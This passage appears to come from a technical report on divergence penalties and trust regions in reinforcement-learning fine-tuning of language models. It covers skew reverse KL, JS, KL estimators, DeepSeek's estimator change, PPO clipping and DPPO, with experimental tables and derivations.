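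Comparing the policy with a mixture makes a large difference in the earlier example, where only a one-in-a-million behaviour earns a reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that behaviour a probability of 2.2% under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. Under skew reverse KL with w = 0.8, it gives the behaviour all but about four millionths of the probability, and under JS all but about two billionths.

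Whether that is good depends on why the reward is high, because these penalties, like reverse KL, penalize new solutions and new ways of cheating alike. For the maximum penalty to exceed a reward gain of 1, β must be above 4.5 with w = 0.8, or above 1.44 with JS.

### CARE-RFT

Li and colleagues ran the best direct test of a skewed penalty in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, using a method they call CARE-RFT. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for 700 steps on the MATH training problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used GRPO, DAPO and Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of a separate ratio for each token. They ran each algorithm with no penalty, with reverse KL and with skew reverse KL. Both penalties had β = 0.04, and the skewed one had w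 = 0.8.

The MATH scores allow four attempts per problem, while the TruthfulQA scores come from a single multiple-choice answer. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To measure it, the researchers sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Each cell below lists the results for no penalty, reverse KL and skew reverse KL, in that order.

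| Model and algorithm | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.102 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.610 / 0.510 / 0.600 | 0.350 / 0.480 / 0.465 | 0.210 / 0.125 / 0.132 |
| 3B, DAPO | 0.660 / 0.570 / 0.642 | 0.312 / 0.478 / 0.461 | 0.240 / 0.129 / 0.134 |
| 3B, GSPO | 0.701 / 0.590 / 0.693 | 0.304 / 0.469 / 0.459 | 0.260 / 0.131 / 0.139 |
| 7B before training | 0.498 | 0.564 | 0.089 |
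| 7B, GRPO | 0.724 / 0.602 / 0.699 | 0.412 / 0.576 / 0.557 | 0.145 / 0.095 / 0.086 |
| 7B, DAPO | 0.761 / 0.641 / 0.740 | 0.420 / 0.548 / 0.541 | 0.151 / 0.090 / 0.099 |
| 7B, GSPO | 0.798 / 0.673 / 0.776 | 0.401 / 0.550 / 0.548 | 0.149 / 0.088 / 0.101 |

The skewed penalty kept between 89% and 97% of the unpenalised gain on MATH, while reverse KL kept between 46% and 64%. The skewed penalty also prevented at least 83% of the drop on TruthfulQA. Reverse KL did slightly better on TruthfulQA in all six comparisons, by up to 0.019, and on calibration in five of them. The pattern was similar on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions to which the correct response is some form of "I don't know". The 3B model gave that response 37% of the time before training, 23% to 25% after training without a penalty, and 33% to 36% after training with either penalty.

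The researchers also varied w, using GRPO on the 3B model with β still at 0.04.

| w | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.132 |
| 0.9 | 0.592 | 0.458 | 0.138 |

They call 0.8 a sweet spot, but they report no error bars, and the 0.008 difference on MATH between 0.8 and 0.9 is too small to rely on. The consistent results across two model sizes and three algorithms are better evidence that the overall trade-off improved.

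It is less clear that the shape of the divergence caused the improvement. With β fixed, raising w to 0.8 also made the penalty 25 times weaker near the starting point, and raising it to 0.9 made it 100 times weaker. Even then, TruthfulQA accuracy was 0.458, compared with 0.350 with no penalty. Perhaps a very light penalty of any kind is enough in this setting. Running reverse KL with β = 0.0016, a twenty-fifth of the value used, would test this, but Li and colleagues didn't vary β.

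The penalty's shape may matter because skew reverse KL doesn't weaken the response evenly. With w = 0.8, it responds to a small change only 4% as strongly as reverse KL when a token's probability hasn't yet moved, but 92% as strongly when the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its old value. Lowering β in ordinary reverse KL would weaken the response by the same proportion for every token. The control would show whether this difference has any practical effect.

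The TruthfulQA result is compatible with the outbidding argument, even though CARE-RFT's penalty is small. CARE-RFT averages the penalty over the tokens of an answer, so the most it can subtract is 0.04 × 0.223, or 0.009. If the rewards of 1 and −1 entered the objective unchanged, raising the share of correct answers by half a percentage point would outweigh the largest possible penalty. A weak penalty can't hold back a change that the reward favours, but it can hold back drift that the reward doesn't favour. The experiment mostly tests the second case, because getting worse at TruthfulQA doesn't make a model better at mathematics.

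### Is the penalty on lost behaviour unbounded?

Li and colleagues' penalty is bounded whether the policy makes a token more likely or less likely. The divergence never exceeds 0.223 nats, and deleting the 10% behaviour adds only 0.020. Li and colleagues say that the penalty is unbounded when a token becomes less likely, and that this difference between the two cases safeguards what the base model knows, but the claim that it is unbounded is wrong if taken literally.

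The marginal penalty, which is a coefficient in the gradient, does go to minus infinity as a token's probability ratio goes to zero. But the gradient on the token's logit also contains the token's own probability, as the derivation in *Distilling What Matters* (2026) shows, and that probability shrinks much faster than the coefficient grows in magnitude. The next table follows the unrewarded behaviour in the 50–50 example as it disappears. The pull is the force that would restore its logit, before multiplication by β.

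| Probability of the unrewarded behaviour | Gap between the two coefficients (skew, w = 0.8) | Pull under skew reverse KL | Pull under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.0038 | 0.0069 |
| 0.0001% | 10.7 | 0.000011 | 0.000014 |

The coefficient gap rises more than fortyfold while the pull falls by a factor of about 2,000. The coefficient also diverges under ordinary reverse KL, whose pull is stronger in every row, so skewing adds no protection on this side.

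The diverging coefficient keeps the policy from completely losing any behaviour the reference could produce. The reward's push against a behaviour also shrinks with the behaviour's probability, so a coefficient that keeps growing must eventually balance any finite reward gap. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Under its assumptions, the optimum gives positive probability to exactly the same outcomes as the reference, whatever the training data. But a positive probability can be tiny. In this example it is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or two in a million answers, so the behaviour is gone for most purposes.

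The "confidence-anchored" in the method's name needs a similar qualification. Li and colleagues describe the anchor as strict where the policy is uncertain and relaxed where it is confident, but the formula contains only the ratio of the two probabilities. The penalty therefore saturates for large relative increases, whether or not the policy is confident. A token that rises from 0.1% to 1% is still unlikely, yet its log-ratio to the mixture is 0.198, close to the cap of 0.223. For a token that rises from 50% to 90%, which the policy now chooses confidently, the log-ratio is 0.093.

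### Skewing tokens or whole answers

A developer can mix the two models' probabilities for each next token, as Li and colleagues do, or their probabilities for complete answers. With ordinary reverse KL, the token divergences add up to the divergence for complete answers, but with a mixture, mixing by token and mixing by answer give different penalties.

To sample from a mixture of whole answers, flip a weighted coin once and let the chosen model write the entire answer. Now suppose that you see only the beginning of the answer. If that prefix is much more typical of the trained policy, the coin probably chose the trained policy, which will then write the next token as well. Moeini and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the weight that the trained policy effectively has at the next token:

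w′ = w π(prefix) / [w π(prefix) + (1 − w) π0(prefix)].

The penalty at that token can be at most ln(1/w′), and this limit shrinks as the answer so far becomes more probable under the trained policy relative to the reference. After a prefix that is 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy, like the GPT-2 continuations at 10 nats, the effective weight with w = 0.8 is 0.99999, and the next token can add at most about 0.00001 nats. The policy could then change the rest of the answer with almost no further penalty. Moeini and colleagues keep the weight fixed at every token to avoid this.

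Fixed token weights cap the penalty at each position, so the limit for a whole answer depends on whether the training code adds up the penalties or averages them. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with w = 0.8, the sum can reach 223 nats, while the average can't exceed 0.223. Multiplying by β = 0.04 gives maximum penalties of 8.9 for the sum and 0.009 for the average. In CARE-RFT, the reward gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 2, which is far larger than the averaged penalty but may be smaller than the summed one.

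Averaging over tokens also means that changing a few important tokens raises the penalty very little. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using answers to problems from a mathematics competition. The JS divergence between the next-token distributions was near zero at more than 83% of positions after DAPO training, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. Yet inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's answers progressively recovered the gains from training. If such a change affects one token in a thousand, the averaged penalty with w = 0.8 rises by at most 0.0002 nats, however much that token affects the rest of the answer.

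## Which anchors bound the gradient?

The caps in the previous section limit the size of a divergence. Training follows the divergence's gradient, which is how fast it changes as the model's weights change, and a quantity with a ceiling can still rise steeply on its way there. Researchers often recommend a penalty because its gradient is bounded, but they use the phrase for four different quantities:

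- The coefficient is the rate at which the divergence changes with one token's probability.
- The logit gradient is the rate at which it changes with one token's logit.
- The expected gradient is the average update to the model's weights over all the tokens and answers that training might sample.
- The sample gradient is the contribution of a single sampled token or answer to that update.

A penalty can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, forward KL has an unbounded coefficient but a bounded logit gradient, and its sample gradient depends on how the training code estimates it.

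### From probabilities to logits

Take a single prefix and let c(a) be the coefficient for token a. Raising the logit of a by a small amount ε raises its probability by επ(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other probability π(b) by επ(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on the divergence gives the logit gradient:

π(a) × [c(a) − c̄],

where c̄ is the average coefficient over the trained policy's own tokens. Only differences between coefficients matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

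For reverse KL, c(a) is ln r(a) + 1 and its average is KL + 1, so the logit gradient is

π(a) × [ln r(a) − KL(π‖π0)].

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) derive this formula in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* and prove that it goes to zero as π(a) goes to zero. In the opposite case, where the policy favours a token that the reference almost never produced, the gradient has no upper bound, but it grows slowly as the reference probability falls. For a token that now has probability one half, the gradient is 3.5 if the reference gave it a probability of one in a million and 5.2 if one in a billion.

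For forward KL, the coefficient is −1/r(a), which goes to minus infinity as the policy drops a token. Its average is −1, and multiplying by π(a) cancels the growth exactly. The logit gradient is simply

π(a) − π0(a).

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that forward KL's gradient on each token's logit always lies between −1 and 1, and that it is non-zero for some token whenever the two policies differ. If a behaviour's probability falls from 50% to almost zero, forward KL still pushes its logit up with a gradient of nearly 0.5, while the gradient from reverse KL almost vanishes.

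### The gradient of a mixture penalty

The coefficient that Li and colleagues give for skew reverse KL is the marginal penalty from the previous section:

c = ln[r/(wr + 1 − w)] + (1 − w)/(wr + 1 − w).

The coefficient's derivative with respect to r, (1 − w)²/[r(wr + 1 − w)²], is always positive, so the coefficient rises with r towards its limit, ln(1/w). For w = 0.8 the limit is 0.223. The coefficient is already 0.2 for a token whose probability hasn't changed, so even a millionfold increase adds only 0.023. The corresponding coefficient for JS, ½ ln[2r/(1 + r)], never exceeds ½ ln 2, or 0.347, but neither coefficient has a lower bound.

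The logit gradients are bounded on both sides. Suppose that a token is less likely under the policy than under the mixture m. Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

π(a) × ln[m(a)/π(a)] ≤ m(a) − π(a) = (1 − w)[π0(a) − π(a)] ≤ 1 − w.

The average coefficient, c̄, lies between 0 and ln(1/w). Together these limits keep the logit gradient between −0.43 and 0.23 for w = 0.8. By the same argument, the range for JS is −0.60 to 0.35.

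The next table shows the logit gradients for a token that had probability one in a million under the reference, as the policy makes it more likely. The values are before multiplication by β, and larger ones push the token's probability back down more strongly.

| Probability under the trained policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS | Skew reverse KL, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.00023 |
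| 50% | 3.45 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 99.99% | 0.0023 | 1.00 | 0.00046 | 0.00068 |

When the token's probability is 50%, reverse KL's gradient is about 25 times as large as JS's and 190 times as large as the skewed penalty's. All three gradients shrink once the token has nearly all the probability, and only forward KL's stays at full strength.

This weakening doesn't move the optimum, because the reward gradient shrinks too. But if the developers correct a faulty reward after the policy has settled on one answer, reverse KL and both mixture penalties will be slow to bring back the other answers, even though their coefficients are large.

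### When one sample dominates

These formulas add up contributions from the whole vocabulary. To save memory, many training programs use only the sampled tokens, and a bounded divergence can then produce very large individual terms. *DyJR*, for example, estimates a JS penalty from stored answers that earlier versions of the model generated. Each stored token contributes

f(r) = r ln r − (r + 1) ln[(r + 1)/2].

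If the stored tokens were an unbiased sample from the reference, the average of f would be twice the JS divergence, and so at most 1.39. But for a single token with large r, f(r) is roughly 0.69r. The token's gradient is r ln[2r/(r + 1)] times ∇ log π(a), and that multiplier also grows roughly as 0.69r.

Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, so r is 500. When the token appears in the sample, it contributes a term of about 340, with a gradient multiplier of about 346. Any other token contributes 0.085. The true average is about 0.42, but roughly 60% of batches of 512 tokens would not contain the rare token, so their average would be 0.085.

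Sampling from the trained policy avoids this problem because the multiplier on ∇ log π(a) is then just the coefficient, which is at most 0.347 for JS. The coefficient can still be very negative when the policy gives a token almost no probability, but its magnitude grows only logarithmically as that probability shrinks.

### k1, k2 and k3

Ordinary reverse KL has a similar problem, and the usual solutions come from a blog post by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. For a token sampled from the trained policy, his three estimators are

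- k1 = ln r,
- k2 = ½ (ln r)², and
- k3 = 1/r − 1 + ln r.

k1 is the definition of reverse KL without the averaging. It is right on average, but it's negative for any token that the policy has made less likely. k3 adds 1/r − 1, which averages to zero because π × (π0/π) sums to 1. The result is still right on average, is never negative, and usually varies less from sample to sample. k2 is never negative either, but its average matches the KL divergence only when the policies are close. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT and DeepSeek used k3 for DeepSeekMath, the model that introduced GRPO.

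To get the penalty's gradient, developers often put an estimate of the penalty in the training loss and let the software differentiate it. But the policy affects reverse KL through both the ratio r for each token and how often each token appears. Once a batch has been sampled, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the ratios.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator gives when code differentiates it in this way:

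- k1 gives ∇ log π(a), which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty adds noise and no pull.
- k2 gives ln r × ∇ log π(a), which averages to the true gradient of reverse KL at that prefix, although k2's value is biased.
- k3 gives (1 − 1/r) × ∇ log π(a), which averages to the gradient of forward KL.

For k3, the term with the 1 averages to zero. Because π(a)/r = π0(a), the average of the 1/r term over the trained policy becomes an average over the reference. This leaves −Σ π0(a) ∇ log π(a), the gradient of forward KL.

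In the report's first example, answer A rose from 90% to 99.9% and answer B fell from 10% to 0.1%. The next table applies the three estimators to that change, treating A and B as single tokens. The code minimises the loss, so a negative multiplier makes the sampled token more likely.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Expected upward pull on B's logit |
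|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.10 | −4.6 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.005 | 10.6 | 0.016 | 0.10 | −4.6 | 0.0047 |
| k3 | 0.005 | 94 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −99 | 0.099 |

On average, k3 pulls B back 21 times as hard as reverse KL would. But all of that net pull depends on a token that appears once in a thousand samples, with a multiplier of −99. That multiplier contains the importance ratio π0/π, so it has the weakness described earlier, that corrections become larger and less frequent as a behaviour becomes rarer. Many developers also clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its overall size exceeds a limit, which removes most of such a correction. If they exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, as DeepSeek has done, the correction may never occur. In practice, the forward KL in GRPO therefore protects a dropped behaviour much less than the formula suggests.

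### A bug or a design?

In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) had already noticed the change of direction. They studied the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged and found that its penalty acts as KL(π0‖π) at those policies. They said it was unclear whether GRPO's designers had intended this.

The term 1/r − 1 is added to reduce noise in the estimate. Multiplying it by any number λ leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies the strength of the forward-KL gradient by λ, so the anchor disappears at λ = 0. Tang and Munos call this a bug. A developer who adjusted λ to reduce noise would unknowingly change the strength of the penalty.

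They also show that the result isn't quite forward KL between whole answers, because GRPO's prefixes come from the trained policy instead of the reference.

Direct differentiation does more harm to a skewed penalty. If the code samples a token from the policy and differentiates ln[π(a)/m(a)], the multiplier is (1 − w)/(wr + 1 − w). This is always positive, so every sampled token becomes less likely. It is largest for tokens that the policy has already made rarer, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. With w = 0.8 and the policies still close, this push is four times as strong as the correct pull toward the reference. The formula from Li and colleagues includes the part that direct differentiation omits, so code that follows it avoids the problem.

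### Does the choice of estimator matter?

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a choice among 100 options, where they could calculate the exact optimum. With k3 in the loss, the policy approached the forward-KL optimum instead of the exponential optimum that the stated objective implies. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems, where k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same reward for a given KL divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy hadn't moved far enough for the direction of the KL divergence to matter.

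To test a larger distance between models, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising reverse KL alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Including each token's effect on the penalties for later tokens reduced the divergence even faster than the correct gradient alone.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3 when placed in the loss, as in GRPO, and in the reward, as in the original RLHF recipe. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that the policy gradient multiplies by ∇ log π. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β values from 0.05 to 1.

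| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL over whole answers | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

They suggest that high bias and variance may explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. Their formula for the bias also allows a more specific explanation. At each token, the expected gradient is the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL. The two nearly cancel while the policy is close to the reference, so the anchor has almost no effect. Further from the reference, subtracting forward KL encourages the policy to drop old behaviour. In the example with A and B, the code penalises each appearance of B by 94, and the expected push on B's logit is 0.094 downwards, almost as strong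 as the upward push from k3 in the loss.

k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable version. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences. The science results count against the idea that forward KL preserves more, since the sciences were outside the training data. But k1 in the reward also accounts for later tokens, which k3 in the loss does not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction. It does show that the forward KL that GRPO applies by accident doesn't reliably preserve other skills.

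Shah and colleagues also trained models on answers from older versions of the policy, as large training systems often do to save time. Both stable versions of the penalty steadied runs that were unstable without one.

### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek later changed the estimator that it had made popular. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers multiply k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the data. This corrects for the age of the samples, but it also changes the gradient on fresh data. Written out, the new penalty is

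π0/π_old − π/π_old + (π/π_old) ln r.

The first term doesn't depend on the current policy, so differentiation removes it. The derivative of the second cancels part of the derivative of the third, which leaves

(π/π_old) × ln r × ∇ log π(a).

On average, this is the true gradient of reverse KL at each prefix. The developers complained that the original k3 gave "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" to tokens much rarer under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise built up and destabilised training. On fresh data, the correction reduces the multiplier for B from −99 to −4.6.

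Those large multipliers also produced the forward-KL gradient, so removing them cuts the expected pull on B's logit from 0.099 to 0.0047. The developers get the penalty they intended but lose some protection for old behaviour, though that protection rarely took effect. They add that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

Other researchers have replaced k3 with k2, which has the same gradient as the corrected version on fresh data. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains models to answer from retrieved documents, does so to remove the bias. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) does so because its penalty compares probabilities for complete answers, which makes k3's exponential term a bigger problem. If an answer is 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, k3 is about 22,000 and k2 is 50.

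### Evidence that boundedness matters

An influential early argument for bounded gradients came from distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher. The teacher serves as the reference policy. In 2024, *DistiLLM* observed that the coefficient in forward KL's gradient becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher favours. Replacing the student's distribution in the KL formula with a mixture of one tenth teacher and nine tenths student keeps the coefficient's size below 9, and this mixture worked better than ordinary KL in the paper's experiments.

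An exploding coefficient is unlikely to fully explain why skewing helps, because the logit gradient of forward KL never exceeds 1, with or without skewing, if the code uses the full vocabulary. *DistiLLM* also makes a stronger argument, that small-batch estimates of a skewed divergence have less error. It warns that too much skew is counterproductive, because modern optimisers scale up small gradients and amplify the remaining error too.

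Piskorz and colleagues provide a more direct test. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They calculated forward and reverse KL over the full vocabulary and clipped the overall gradient norm at 1. Every norm they recorded before clipping exceeded that limit, and reverse KL produced much larger and more variable gradients than forward KL, with sharp early spikes. As expected from the logit gradients, accuracy with reverse KL deteriorated substantially when the researchers turned clipping off, while forward KL still worked at higher learning rates.

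They suggest that the optimiser makes the spikes more harmful. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. A spike moves the model in an unhelpful direction and also inflates that average, which shrinks the later updates that would have corrected the move.

Stability alone didn't preserve skills, however. With clipping on, scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher, whichever divergence the researchers used. The learning rate remained the main influence on forgetting when they turned clipping off.

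The study didn't include skew KL or JS, and distillation is a hard case for reverse KL because the student starts far from the teacher. Reinforcement learning usually starts with the two policies identical, where all these penalties have zero gradient. The mean absolute value of ln r over the policy's samples also can't exceed the KL divergence by more than 2/e, or 0.74, so a run that keeps its KL small avoids a large expected reverse-KL gradient, even if a few samples have large ones. Bounded gradients are therefore likely to matter most in long runs with weak penalties, where the policy moves far from its starting point. Clipping helps there too, but it scales down the whole update, so when the penalty's gradient spikes, the model also learns less from the reward in that step.

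A vanishing gradient can be as much of a problem as an exploding one. Cho and colleagues gave a teacher a document containing 64 random codes and trained a student, the same Qwen3-1.7B model without the document, to match its answers. The student had to raise the probability of tokens that were unlikely under its own distribution. In the easiest of the four conditions they plotted, forward KL reached its ceiling within 100 steps, while reverse KL was still improving at step 400. With a larger alphabet, which made each correct symbol less likely at the start, reverse KL increasingly failed.

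The same task arises when an anchor has to restore behaviour that the policy has dropped. Forward KL over the full vocabulary restores the missing gradient, but only at prefixes that training visits. When the codes grew from 23 to 64 tokens at about the same overall difficulty, forward KL still worked well on the teacher's answers but stopped working on the student's own, because a student that gets the first symbol wrong never trains on the rest of the correct code.

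The final table compares the divergences on all four tests. The expected gradients are per token. The bounds on them assume that the code uses the full vocabulary or a correct estimator, and that small changes in the network's weights cause limited changes in its logits.

| Divergence | Coefficient | Logit gradient | Expected gradient | Sample gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Unbounded in both directions | Unbounded for new behaviour, vanishes for dropped behaviour | Unbounded, but small while the KL is small | Grows with the size of ln r, using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss |
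| Forward KL | Unbounded for dropped behaviour | Between −1 and 1, and stays strong for dropped behaviour | Bounded | Bounded on samples from the reference; grows like 1/r using k3 in the loss |
| Skew reverse KL | At most ln(1/w), but unbounded for dropped behaviour | Bounded, vanishes for dropped behaviour | Bounded | On the policy's samples, capped for new behaviour and grows like ln(1/r) for dropped behaviour |
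| JS | At most ½ ln 2, but unbounded for dropped behaviour | Bounded, vanishes for dropped behaviour | Bounded | As for skew reverse KL on the policy's samples; grows like r on the reference's |

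## Do trust regions and clipping hold a policy near its start?

Recipes such as DAPO drop the KL penalty and rely only on a trust region to keep the policy near its starting point. A trust region limits how far one round of training can move the policy from the version that generated the data. The policy may still end up far from its starting point, depending on how these small steps add up over hundreds of rounds.

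### From mixtures to divergences

The idea of a trust region began with a mixture of policies, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002 while looking for an update rule that could not make a policy worse. Data from an old policy show which actions did better than average in the situations it reached, but a new policy may reach different situations, where those data are a poor guide.

Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds the policy π′ that looks best on the old data and moves only part of the way towards it:

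π_new = w π′ + (1 − w) π_old.

In every situation, the agent follows π′ with probability w and the old policy otherwise. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount γ slightly below 1. Let L be the prediction of J from the old data, which assumes that the new policy meets the same situations as the old one. Kakade and Langford proved a lower bound on J, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give in a slightly weaker but simpler form:

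J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2aγw²/(1 − γ)².

To find a, average the advantage of π′'s actions in each situation and take the largest absolute value.

The predicted gain is proportional to w, but the possible error is proportional to w², because the prediction goes wrong only if the agent departs from the old policy once, which takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and then departs again there. Each departure has probability w. A small enough w therefore guarantees an improvement whenever π′ looks better than the old policy. If γ = 0.9, a = 0.1 and the average advantage of π′ is 0.05, the predicted gain is 0.5w and the possible error is 18w². The guaranteed improvement is then largest at w ≈ 0.014, where it is only 0.0035.

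The mixture also keeps every action's probability at or above 1 − w times its old value, so the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one can't exceed ln(1/(1 − w)). Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, set w = 1 − e^(−δ) to match a KL limit δ. They also explain that the original method saw little use because it needs fresh value estimates for the current policy before each update and is hard to make converge with neural networks. An exact mixture is also awkward to store, since it contains 101 networks after 100 rounds.

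Schulman and colleagues kept the argument and removed the mixture. In Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the new policy can be anything, and D, the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any situation, takes the place of w:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4bγD²/(1 − γ)²,

where b is the largest absolute advantage of any action. If two distributions differ by a total variation of D, it is possible to draw from both at once so that the draws agree with probability at least 1 − D. The new policy then behaves like a mixture that departs from the old one with probability D. Total variation squared is never more than KL, so the largest KL divergence from the old policy to the new one can replace D² in the bound.

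The practical algorithm loses much of this guarantee. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the coefficient on the divergence is 39,600, which would make every step tiny. TRPO instead maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the average KL divergence. It tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, but the theorem doesn't cover a fixed limit on an average. The proofs also assume accurate values for essentially every action in every situation. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the guarantees often fail when a network has to approximate those values.

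The gap is wider for language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for answers of T tokens with no discount. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the possible error is 2T(T − 1)D². At 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in three of the paper's five large experiments, this error exceeds the largest possible gain unless D is below about 0.00006. The paper's algorithm allows changes of 0.15 or 0.2 at a token. The paper also proves a bound with an error of four times the expected sum of the total variations over the answer, but that sum would have to be below 0.5 for the error to stay under the largest possible gain. The theory gives a good reason to limit a divergence, but it doesn't justify the limits used in practice.

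### PPO's clip, step by step

TRPO's constraint requires calculations about the curvature of the objective, which are too expensive for large networks. PPO, from 2017, replaces the constraint with a simple rule for each sampled token:

1. The current policy generates a batch of answers, and the training code stores the probability π_old that it gave to each token.
2. The code takes several gradient steps on the batch. At each step it recalculates the ratio r = π/π_old for every sampled token.
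3. It computes two products, r × A and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A. The clip function replaces any r outside the interval with the nearer end.
4. It uses the smaller of the two products as that token's contribution to the objective.

The interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is a typical choice. Four cases show the effect of taking the smaller product.

| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped product | Effect on the token |
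|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None, because the clipped product is constant |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Training raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | None, because the clipped product is constant |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | Training lowers its probability |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only if the token's probability ratio has left the clipping interval and the update would push the ratio further out. Updates that would bring the ratio back keep their full gradient.

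Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further outside the interval, but it doesn't limit how far the ratio can move. On the first gradient step of each batch, every ratio is 1 apart from rounding, so the clip does nothing and one large step can carry ratios well past the interval. Once a token is clipped, its gradient is zero, so nothing in its own term pulls the ratio back. Because all tokens share the network's weights, updates to other tokens can move it further still. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, following earlier work on PPO, that clipping neither strictly bounds the ratio nor enforces any well-defined divergence limit.

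The clip also tests only the token that the old policy sampled, out of a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. The average of |r − 1| over the old policy's choices is exactly twice the total variation between the old and new policies. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single sample and compares the estimate with 0.2.

Qi and colleagues use two tokens to show how poorly the probability ratio can measure the size of a change. The first token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO blocks further increases, although only 0.0099 of probability has moved. The second token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the clipping interval, so PPO allows further decreases, although 19 times as much probability has moved. Total variation and reverse KL are both larger for the second change. Reverse KL is 0.036 nats for the first and 0.43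 nats for the second if all other tokens count as one alternative.

A fixed clipping interval leaves the least room for tokens that start out rare. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 8%, which may rise by at most 1.6 percentage points per round although it is 92 points short of 100%.

To find out which tokens this affects, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and listed the 50 tokens that PPO's rule blocked most often in good answers and the 50 it blocked most often in bad ones. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which the researchers regard as important for reasoning. But they also include "the" and the comma, and without a baseline they can't show that the rule singles out important tokens. In a better test, the researchers removed both the upper and lower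 clipping limits for tokens whose old probability was below 10%, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned substantially faster. This worked better than removing only the upper limit, which did little to speed up learning, or only the lower limit, which gave a fast start followed by a decline.

### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's one-sided rule but changes the test. It removes a token's gradient if the update would push the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence between the two policies at that position is already above a threshold δ. The simplest version treats the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else, so the total variation is |π − π_old| for the sampled token. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens did no better.

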